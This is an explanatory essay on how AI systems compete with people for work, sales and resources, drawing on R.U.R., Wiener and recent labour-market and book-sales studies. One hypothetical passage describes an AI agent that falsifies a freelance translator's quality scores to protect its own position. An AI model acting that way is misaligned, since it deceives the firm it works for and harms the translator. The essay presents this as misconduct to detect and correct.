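# How AI systems compete with humans outside science-fiction scenarios of rebellion

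## What it means for an AI system to compete with a person

Two parties compete when one's gain of something scarce leaves less for the other, whether or not either intends it. Shops compete for customers, and trees compete for light. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can compete with people in the same sense, for work, sales, readers, electricity or influence, without having wishes of its own. The rebellion scenario familiar from fiction is a different contest, in which AI systems with their own aims turn on humans and seize control. Some serious forecasts share that outline. The play that gave English the word "robot" contains both ideas, one after the other, so it is a useful example for distinguishing them.

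The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920. The play opened in Prague in 1921 and reached New York a year later, according to Seton Hill University's page on it. Nemenyi (2023), in *Robot Makes Free*, dates the English word "robot" to that Broadway production, on 9 October 1922. Paul Selver's English version appeared in print in 1923. Selver merged two of the Robots and toned down the ending, according to the Seton Hill site's introduction, *RUR*.

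In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a company on an island manufactures artificial workers and sells them by the thousand. In the first act, one of the managers explains that the Robots have no will or passion. They are attractive because they are cheap. A Robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, does the work of two and a half men, and runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Busman, the business manager, expects any factory that does not buy them immediately to fail. When Alquist, the company's builder, remarks that all the workers in the world will be unemployed, Domin, the general manager, agrees and promises that goods will soon cost practically nothing.

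In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, ten years pass before the second act, and in that time workmen in America have smashed Robots, other people have armed Robots against the workmen, and governments have turned Robots into soldiers. Universities petition for a limit on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering. Dr. Gall, who runs the company's experiments, describes people as "superfluous" after thirty years of competition. The Robots also revolt. They form an organisation at Havre, declare man their enemy and begin killing everyone. The managers, besieged in the factory, quarrel over the cause. Gall confesses that he made a few hundred Robots more irritable and more human. Busman answers that these were one in a million and blames the number of Robots, which demand had determined, while Alquist blames dividends. According to the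 Seton Hill page, Čapek thought critics paid the Robots too much attention, since he was more interested in men.

Samuel Butler's satire *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) treats machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves because people choose which designs to keep. Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, and he published the satire as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, signed "Cellarius". His machines feel no avarice, jealousy or ambition. They advance because more people every day spend their working lives tending and improving them, until people are to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The only war in the letter is the one Butler urges people to declare on the machines. He adds that if people find they cannot do without machines, their servitude has already begun.

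In *Cybernetics* (1948), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, compared automatic machines to slaves. An owner pays for the upkeep of a slave or a machine but pays neither a wage, so anyone who sells the same labour has to match the cost of upkeep. Wiener wrote that no pick-and-shovel labourer can live on a wage low enough to undercut a steam shovel, and that computing machines would devalue routine judgement as the shovel had devalued manual labour. He expected skilled scientists and administrators to survive, as skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution, but thought a person of average ability would have nothing left to sell that anyone would pay for. In *The Human Use of Human Beings: Cybernetics and Society* (1950), he added that machine labour is economically equivalent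 to slave labour, whatever one thinks about the machine's feelings.

Čapek's prices illustrate this. If a Robot costs 0.75 cents an hour and does the work of 2.5 men, an employer who can have the Robot will pay a man at most 0.3 cents (0.75 ÷ 2.5) for an hour of the same work. Busman boasts that bread has fallen to two cents a pound, but a labourer earning 0.3 cents an hour would have to work nearly seven hours to buy a pound. People whose wages fall faster than prices can afford less, even when goods are cheap. Domin promises abundance but never explains who will distribute it to people without wages.

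Wiener expected the new tools to become established within ten to twenty years and cause far worse unemployment than in the 1930s. Instead, American unemployment in the 1950s and 1960s stayed far below its Depression level. His reasoning about wages holds only where the machine does the same job as the worker, and he named exceptions himself, including the corner grocery and the garage. He also did not discuss the new work that cheaper production might create.

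### Three ways to lose a client

The word "compete" covers three different relations between AI systems and people, which an invented example can help distinguish. A freelance translator earns $40,000 a year, including $5,000 from a firm that pays her $50 a page to translate 100 pages of product manuals. One January, the firm stops sending her manuals.

A translator may lose work to another translator who drafts with an AI tool and charges a lower price, $25 a page. A tool here means a system that acts for a person or firm, who keeps what the system gains. One person has outdone another with better equipment. If the first translator buys the same tool, the two can compete on equal terms again, though probably at the lower price.

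Alternatively, no other person may have taken the translator's work. The firm runs its manuals through a translation system for a few dollars and publishes the result, so AI output has replaced human output in a market. The firm keeps most of the saving, and the company that sells the system keeps the rest. Buying the same system would not help the translator, because the firm no longer wants a translator, even one who uses the system.

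In the remaining case, the firm has put an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps toward a goal with little human direction, in charge of its suppliers. The translator's corrections keep exposing the agent's mistakes, and the agent, which now acts to keep its position, falsifies her quality scores until the firm drops her. The agent is pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, against the interests of both the translator and the firm. The firm would object if it knew, and the remedy is to detect the behaviour and correct or withdraw the system.

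She is $5,000 short in every version, and she could not tell from her accounts which one had happened. Someone who takes "compete" to mean only what the deceitful agent does will conclude that no competition exists until an AI system misbehaves.

Wiener drew one of these distinctions in response to Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had imagined in *Le Monde* a machine that would govern by predicting how populations behave. Wiener feared that a person or a group would use such a machine to increase their control over everyone else. He did not think it would take control by itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also distinguishes misuse, in which a human uses AI to gain power, from the problem of a system that gathers resources because they help with its task. In practice the relations overlap, since a firm that replaces its translators with software is usually also trying to undersell another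 firm.

### Substitutes, complements and losses

Whether the translator loses income to an AI system depends on whether the system is a substitute for what she sells or a complement to it. A substitute is something a buyer can choose instead of another thing, so having more of it lowers demand for the other. A steam shovel, for example, is a substitute for a man with a pick. A complement makes another thing more useful and so raises demand for it, as cheap cameras did for film.

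One and the same system can be both. Suppose the firm has AI draft its manuals and pays the translator $15 a page to check them. For 100 pages she now receives $1,500 in place of $5,000. But translation has become cheap, and the firm may decide to translate documents that it used to leave in English. She is back at $5,000 if it sends her 5,000 ÷ 15, or about 333 pages. Below that volume the system has on balance replaced her work, and above it the system has raised the demand for it. Nobody can read the answer off the software, since it depends on how many more pages the firm wants once pages are cheap. (Checking is also quicker than translating, so she may have hours left to sell elsewhere, if anyone is buying.)

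AI systems can compete with people for rival resources even when they do not compete for their work. A resource is rival if one user's consumption makes it unavailable to others, as with a plot of land or electricity at a given hour. A finished translation is not rival, since a thousand people can read it at once. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises the possibility that a human economy and an AI economy could exist side by side on a finite planet and conflict over energy, land or minerals. A footnote allows an exception if the AI economy operates entirely in space. The paper then turns to AI systems that disregard human property rights and capture all physical capital, but competition for resources does not depend on this, because buyers who respect property rights can still bid against each other for the same electricity.

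Finally, a loss can be absolute or relative. The translator suffers an absolute loss if her income falls from $40,000 to $35,000. She suffers a relative loss if she still earns $40,000 while the incomes of the people around her rise from $40,000 to $80,000. A relative loss of income can lead to an absolute loss when people bid for something in fixed supply, such as flats in one city, because others can now outbid her for a flat she could once afford.

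### What rebellion scenarios assume

Rebellion scenarios usually assume intent, unity, open conflict and a decisive moment. The later acts of *R.U.R.* have all four. Radius, the Robots' leader, wants to be master over people, and Robots throughout the world act on one manifesto. They surround the factory and storm it with guns and bombs. The decisive moment comes when the lamp goes out and the defenders realise that the electric works have fallen. Some stories lack one or more of these elements. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, acts alone. Recent writing on catastrophic risk also doesn't assume hatred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, because poorly specified objectives, harmful human use and unsafe institutional incentives can all produce dangerous behaviour without malice.

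None of this happens in the first act, where the Robots want nothing. Competition among the factories that buy them sets the pace, because an owner who holds back goes out of business. Nobody fights until workmen attack the machines. The change happens one order at a time, with five thousand Robots for New York and fifteen thousand for Hamburg, much as the translator loses work when a client doesn't send an email. Because the change is gradual, people who are waiting for a battle have no particular day on which to start objecting.

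In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a well-known argument against the assumption that AI systems would intend to rebel. They argue that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and that it does not supply the goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built the urge to survive into even simple nervous systems. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, and humans have come to associate intelligence with the drive to dominate. But female Asian elephants, which are also intelligent, live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance at all. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no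 need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An organism needs food and energy to survive, and its values grow out of that need. A language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so in Heylighen's view it has no motive of its own to preserve itself, dominate others or compete for resources.

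All of this may be right about motives, although critics reply that a system could seek resources as a means to a goal that people gave it. But motives hardly matter for competition. The steam shovel had no motives, and it still displaced labourers. Heylighen's language model has no desire for electricity, but the company that runs it buys electricity, and nobody else can use the kilowatt-hours the model uses.

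Zador and LeCun would accept much of this, since they count economic disruption among the real risks and expect that some workers will not keep up. Their closing reassurance that even in the worst case the robots will remain "under our command" is weaker, because "our" includes people who have no control over the machines. A translator doesn't command the translation system a firm uses in her place, and she can lose as much work to a system that obeys its owner perfectly as to one that obeys nobody.

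### Five questions for any case

Asking what the machine wants therefore settles very little. Five other questions do more.

1. What is scarce? It may be a commission, an hour of somebody's attention or a megawatt on a winter evening. Where nothing is scarce there is no competition, however capable the system.
2. Who keeps the gain? It is seldom the AI system. Hallemeier, who trains the Robots in Čapek's play, finds the idea of paying them wages comical, because there is nothing they would want to buy. The money goes to users, buyers, vendors or shareholders, and knowing which of them has it tells a government whom a tax would have to reach.
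3. Does anyone intend the loss? The rival translator means to win the contract, the firm means only to save money, and the deceitful agent acts to get rid of her. People can also foresee a loss without aiming at it, as Domin foresaw the unemployment.
4. How large is it? The $5,000 is an eighth of the translator's income. A fair estimate compares her position with what would have happened without the AI system, since firms drop translators for other reasons too, and it counts whatever new work she finds.
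5. What rule or choice could change it? That depends on who is free to act. A single factory owner who refuses to buy Robots goes bankrupt, whereas a limit that binds every factory ruins nobody for obeying it. The universities in *R.U.R.* ask for such a limit, and the shareholders, the governments and the manufacturers each have a reason to refuse.

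## Young workers in occupations that AI can do

AI's effect on the translator's income depended on how many more pages her client wanted once they became cheaper. The same holds for whole occupations, which economists analyse with the task model of automation. This model treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases missing receipts, reconciles accounts and calms clients before a tax deadline. Software that enters invoices takes over only the first of these tasks.

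DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also increase demand for labour by raising productivity, for instance when lower costs bring in more customers. It may also create new tasks, such as checking the software's output.

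### The same tool in two firms

Two hypothetical firms each have 12 employees and need six hours of work to produce a report. An AI tool then takes over three hours of that work at negligible cost, and both firms halve their price per report.

One firm writes reports that the law requires. Its clients need only one a year, so orders rise by only 10%, and the firm needs 12 × 0.5 × 1.1 = 6.6 people. The other sells market studies to shopkeepers, most of whom could not afford one at the old price. Its orders rise to 2.5 times their old level, so it needs 12 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 15 people. Employment would stay the same if orders exactly doubled. At half the price, customers would then spend as much in total as before.

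Now suppose someone must spend half an hour checking each report for the tool's mistakes. Labour per report rises from 3 hours to 3.5, so the firm with the captive clients needs 7.7 people and the other firm needs 17.5. The checking saves about one job at the firm with the captive clients, which still loses more than four.

All this assumes that prices fall. If the firm that sells market studies keeps its old price and takes the saving as profit, orders stay the same and it needs six people. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to bring larger productivity gains over the next three years and to reduce employment moderately, but did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If they are right about prices, lower costs will create few jobs in France until competitors force prices down.

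People with the same job title can also fare differently. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) applied a task model to language models. In their model, workers in highly exposed office occupations who specialise in processing information leave and earn less, while those who deal with customers or coordinate others stay and earn more.

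### What American payrolls show

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, whose American clients together employ over 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records include the ages and job titles of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The three Stanford economists first published the paper in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

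They rank occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or speed up. For their main measure, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rated the tasks that a standard American database lists for each occupation. They sort the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. The ratings estimate what a language model could do with a task, not whether any employer uses one for it.

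The economists find no widespread loss of jobs across the economy, the first of six facts the paper reports. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed groups. If it had also risen by 10% in the most exposed groups, there would have been 110 young workers in those occupations in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022, instead of 89. The shortfall of 21 workers is 19% of 110, which is the paper's headline figure. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap.

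The 19% is therefore a relative gap, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Employment fell by 11% in exposed occupations, which employed about 57% of the age group in November 2022, and rose by 10% in the comparison group. Weighting the two changes gives 0.57 × (−11) + 0.43 × 10, or about −2%, close to the 1.9% fall in total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample. A relative gap can also count one person twice. If a graduate fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a care assistant, she lowers the number in exposed occupations and raises the number in the comparison group.

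The third fact is that the gap has grown. By the same measure it stood at 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and then 16% as their main result, but those estimates adjusted for changes at each firm and do not belong in one series with the 19%.)

The sixth fact is that pay has hardly changed. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that AI is most able to assist, so some changes in pay may have gone unrecorded. Another possibility raised in the paper is that wages are slow to change.

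### Fewer openings

The fourth fact is that the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, such as programmers and clerks, rather than dismissing unusually many. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

This makes the loss hard to see. Dismissed workers receive notice and usually know why, but applicants whom no firm hires get a few polite refusals or no reply, and can't tell whether the reason was an AI system, a budget cut or a better applicant. Counts of layoffs don't include them. First jobs are scarce, and an employer who decides not to advertise one intends no harm to anyone in particular.

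Hiring also affects the size of the youngest age group more directly than that of older groups. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, illustrate this with an imaginary profession that has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because everybody is a year older and nobody is 22. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues have aged into them. A general hiring freeze, whatever its cause, can therefore look as if it targeted young workers.

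Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown could hurt exposed young workers more, since many of them enter the labour market only after college. But they find a similar gap in jobs that require no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, an age group in which exposed and less exposed occupations rely more equally on new entrants. They conclude that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than ageing explains.

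One proposed explanation for why AI would affect beginners most is that they have mostly codified knowledge, the formal, documented kind that schools and manuals teach. They have had little time to gain tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and from mentors, as when a claims handler learns which angry letters will lead to lawsuits. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge.

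To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on codified knowledge, measured mainly by required education, and on tacit knowledge, measured mainly by required experience and on-the-job training. Employment of beginners grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. When they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the finding about beginners loses statistical significance, but the finding about experienced workers remains significant.

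The fifth fact concerns how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of users' requests that separates automation, where the user hands the task to the AI, from uses that complement the user's own work. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew more slowly in occupations with a higher automation share, by about 10 percentage points per standard deviation. This association weakens steadily with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more complementary use. The main version of the index covers only Claude's consumer app, where use may differ from what employers automated, but later versions that include business use give a similar result for automation.

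If the pattern lasts, it could eventually hurt employers too. Beginners become experienced workers by doing beginners' tasks, so a firm that stops hiring them for a few years saves money now but will have to find its senior staff elsewhere. However, a firm that keeps training beginners when others don't bears the cost alone and may lose them to rivals, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

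### Denmark, France and Canada

ADP's records show which occupations AI could affect but not which employers use it. Danish data cover both. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. In the late 2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of each worker's earnings and hours.

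The two economists used a difference-in-differences method. They took the change in earnings among people who use chatbots and subtracted the change among similar people who do not, which removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were close to zero, including for people who used a chatbot every day. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

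Chatbots did change the work itself. Where employers encouraged their use and supplied both the software and training, 93% of workers had used one at work, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. About 17% of users at workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output, against 8% at workplaces without them. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect average earnings.

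The Danish result most relevant to the American findings comes from comparing workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations declined in Denmark too, but the trend was no different between the two groups. If chatbots were replacing beginners, one would expect a steeper decline where people use them.

That is strong evidence against a large effect by the end of 2024, when the Danish data stop. Since then, the American gap has widened and AI systems have become far more capable. Comparing firms that use chatbots with firms that don't can also miss harm to beginners. If a firm with chatbots wins customers from a firm without them, and the second firm stops hiring, the comparison would make chatbots appear to help beginners. It would also miss employers who stop hiring because they expect to need fewer people soon, if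 firms with and without chatbots do so equally.

An American study that also looks inside firms reached a different result. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it advertised for staff to integrate AI. According to AI World's summary of their paper, junior hiring slowed sharply at these firms from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements for AI staff capture the use of chatbots, which people can start using without a specialist.

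Economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris studied hiring in more than 1,500 occupations in France up to March 2026. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports their finding that hires of 21-to-29-year-olds on permanent contracts fell by 28.3% from November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That gap of 20.8 percentage points compares with 3.8 among workers over 50. Employers do not seem to have switched to temporary contracts, since hires on all contracts fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in the least exposed. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the decline in exposed occupations at 75,000 permanent hires over a year.

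The French figure of 28.3% isn't comparable with the American 19%, because it describes hires rather than the number of people in work. The number of young French workers' permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations. If an occupation has 100 young workers, and 30 leave and 30 arrive each year, these changes would reduce departures to about 23 and arrivals to between 21 and 22. The occupation would lose only one or two young workers a year, even though people trying to enter it would have over a quarter fewer openings.

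The French economists also used a survey of some 6,000 firms, of which nearly 600 reported using AI intensively. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the trend in hiring young people since late 2022 has been worse at these firms than at others, with no statistically significant fall in their total employment. This differs from the Danish result. However, the survey measured intensity only in early 2026, long after the gap in hiring had opened, and some firms may have turned to AI because they were already trying to save on staff.

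In Canada, hiring of young workers fell more in jobs where AI can do less, the reverse of the American and French pattern. Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys up to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* compares the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for 15-to-29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, says the effects of American tariffs and rapid population growth are hard to separate from those of AI.

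Other Canadian studies also found that the problem is in hiring. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards (CSLS, 2026) attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and almost none of it to people losing jobs. The Bank of Canada studied workers of all ages and found that those in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more difficulty finding a job since 2019, but lose or leave jobs at about the same rate as others. This trend began before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

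Even within a single occupation, such as software development, it is hard to tell how much of a fall in hiring is due to AI. In France, permanent hires of developers and computer engineers aged 21 to 29 fell by 42% between 2022 and 2026. Hires of experienced developers also fell, though by less, so at least part of the decline is a slump in the whole occupation. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Mehdi suspects that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting since. In the United States, a tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped firms from deducting the cost of developing software in the year they spent the money, which may also have held back hiring. However, developers cannot explain the American gap, which is almost unchanged when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave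 out computer occupations.

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 employed American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, the workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Yet layoffs and job advertisements showed no statistically significant response to exposure to generative AI. The result on layoffs fits well with the payroll data, in which the people having difficulty are those still waiting to be hired.

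### Rival explanations

Lower interest rates should bring entry-level jobs back if high rates stopped firms from hiring beginners, but they will not if AI was the cause.

Iscenko and Curto Millet, two Google economists writing for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argue that rising interest rates explain the decline in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April of that year, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and then fell sharply. By June 2023, almost half of the decline in the paper's two main examples, software engineering and customer service, had already happened. Firms could hardly have reorganised around AI so fast. OpenAI did not sell a version of ChatGPT with corporate privacy guarantees until August 2023, and at the end of that year fewer than 10%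 of large American businesses planned to use AI in the following six months. Advertisements for junior and senior posts also fell roughly in parallel.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded part of this in their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. When they control for everything that affects a firm's employment as a whole, the decline among exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024, so they accept that something other than AI caused at least part of the earlier fall.

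Brynjolfsson and colleagues dispute that interest rates explain the rest. Both sides cite research by Zens and colleagues on how monetary policy affects different occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to its finding that higher rates hit workers in easily automated tasks especially hard. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained the study's data and found that occupations with high AI exposure are on average less sensitive to interest rates, since the most sensitive include construction. Accounting for this sensitivity changes their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. They acknowledge that the data cover rate changes before 2020, which worked mostly through industries that make goods, and that the increases of 2022 may have affected offices differently.

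The timing is clearer evidence that interest rates are not the whole explanation. The gap kept widening until June 2026, even as rates stabilised and then fell. The Google economists' data on job advertisements end in August 2025, so their critique explains the beginning of the decline better than its continuation.

A broader version of the argument is that the business cycle is to blame. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes an economy in which firms hire and dismiss few people, which hurts newcomers first because they depend on vacancies. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag add that employment rates of young adults at every level of education have grown more slowly than those of other workers. A technology that replaces graduates' office work would not obviously cause this. Neither argument explains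 why young people in exposed occupations have done so much worse than other young people.

Education is the more serious difficulty. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, their estimate drops from 18 percentage points to 9 and is only marginally significant. In a larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, it drops from 19 to 6 and is no longer significant. The reason for these drops is disputed. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and the unadjusted estimates may wrongly attribute this to AI. Or AI may replace what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few pairs of occupations that differ in exposure but not in education.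 Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 as the ends of a range.

Part of the decline came before ChatGPT. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Their relative position rose to about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 took these workers below their pre-pandemic position, so this part of the fall needs another explanation, though not necessarily AI. Remote work is one candidate, because beginners may learn less from colleagues they seldom meet. Its effect may also be hard to separate from that of AI. The French economists suggest that remote work led firms to write down their procedures, which made the tasks easier to automate.

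Finally, ADP's clients don't represent the whole economy, because large firms and exposed occupations are overrepresented among them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's data with the American Community Survey, a household survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in ADP's data and 2 in the survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed occupations did better than others according to the survey and slightly worse according to ADP. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this difference. Until someone explains the rest, the 19% is best read as a figure for ADP's clients, and as stronger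 evidence about offices than about hospitals or schools.

The combined evidence makes it likely that job prospects have worsened for young people trying to enter AI-exposed office occupations in the United States, for some reason particular to those occupations. AI is a plausible cause of part of this decline, more so from 2024 onwards than before, but nobody yet knows how large that part is. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen decline to treat any single study, including their own, as definitive.

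### How to settle the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal as frequent data on everybody in employment, with ages and occupations. That would show whether young people missing from the payrolls of ADP's clients have found work at small firms that use another payroll service. To find out why they are missing, researchers also need to know which firms use AI, for which tasks and since when. They need to record this at the time, because the French survey shows that an answer from 2026 reveals little about a decision in 2023.

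Even with perfect records, it would be hard to isolate AI's effect on hiring, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A growing firm may buy AI because it has money to spend, and a struggling one because it needs to cut costs, but their hiring would differ even without AI. To remove this problem, a government or large vendor could run an experiment, offering subsidised AI tools and training to randomly chosen firms first and to the others a year or two later, while researchers track how many beginners each group hires.

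The lottery should pick whole towns or regions rather than single firms. If one accounting office gets the tools and takes clients from the office across the street, comparing the two offices misleads in the same way as in Denmark. A count of all the beginners hired by accountants in the town would include both offices. Some of the effect would still spread to other towns, because towns trade with each other. A lottery also can't remove the effect of expectations. An employer in a town without the subsidy reads the same news, and may leave a junior post empty because of what she thinks AI will be able to do by the time a new recruit is trained.

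## Novels and songs sold beside AI-generated work

Novelists and musicians who sell directly to the public have no employer, so payroll data is little help in measuring how AI affects their income. They depend on the money and time people spend on reading and listening, and on a limited number of places on bestseller lists and recommended playlists. AI-generated novels and songs can take some of that money, time and space even when most people would prefer a human work.

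AI-generated works compete with human-made ones through dilution, a fall in earnings or attention per work because works enter a market faster than its revenue grows. Suppose the readers of a small genre spend $100,000 a year on 100 novels, all by human authors, and each novel earns $1,000. Other people then publish 100 AI-generated novels, each of which sells half as well as a human-written one. If readers spend no more than before, each human-written novel now earns $667 and each AI-generated one $333, so the human authors have lost a third of their income. With 400 AI-generated novels instead of 100, each human-written novel would earn only $333.

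Average earnings per novel can also fall without any loss to human authors. If readers spend $20,000 on the 100 AI-generated novels instead of on films, the human authors still earn $1,000 each, but the average for all 200 novels drops to $600. Finding out whether human authors are losing money therefore requires separate figures for human-written books.

### Self-published novels on Amazon

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines self-published novels on Amazon. Its random sample contains 14,419 e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, and leaves out books that hardly anyone bought. About 60% are romances, and most of the rest are fantasy, horror, crime, science fiction or general fiction. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales, prices and sales ranks up to June 2026.

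None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI-generated text, so the researchers ran the full text of each through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that splits chapters into short passages and classifies each passage separately. They then sorted the books into three groups by the share of passages flagged. The table gives each group's share of the books, and of sales and revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

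| Passages flagged as AI | Books | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than 25% of their passages flagged as AI-generated sold on average about half as many copies as books with no AI text. They did even worse among top sellers, making up only 10% of the best-selling 5% of books.

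However, AI-heavy books' share of the sample's sales rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Books with a little AI text had another 19%. When the researchers ranked the sampled books in each genre by sales, AI-heavy books came to make up 31% of the new arrivals in the top 25.

The gains from AI-heavy books go mostly to other authors and to Amazon, which takes a commission, so human authors are in the same position as a translator whose rival drafts with an AI tool. Some of the authors who use AI rely on volume. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a press report about a writer known as Coral Hart, who released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in one year and sold around 50,000 copies, an average of at most 250 per book. Others have bestsellers. Readers spent $1.7 million in a year on eight AI-heavy titles under one author's name, and $643,000 on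 a single book. Of the 385 authors who kept publishing AI-heavy books after their first, 287 released more books per month than before.

Books with no AI text earned less per book in seven of eight genres when released in 2025 than when released in 2023. The researchers counted only revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days. Their revenue per book rose only in the genre that combines fantasy, the supernatural and horror, by 35%. Across all books, including those with AI text, revenue per book fell in six of the eight genres.

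### How far the Amazon data support dilution

In the Amazon study, the number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. These are the study's least informative figures because the sample contains no books from before January 2023. The count therefore starts near zero and would have risen sharply in any case.

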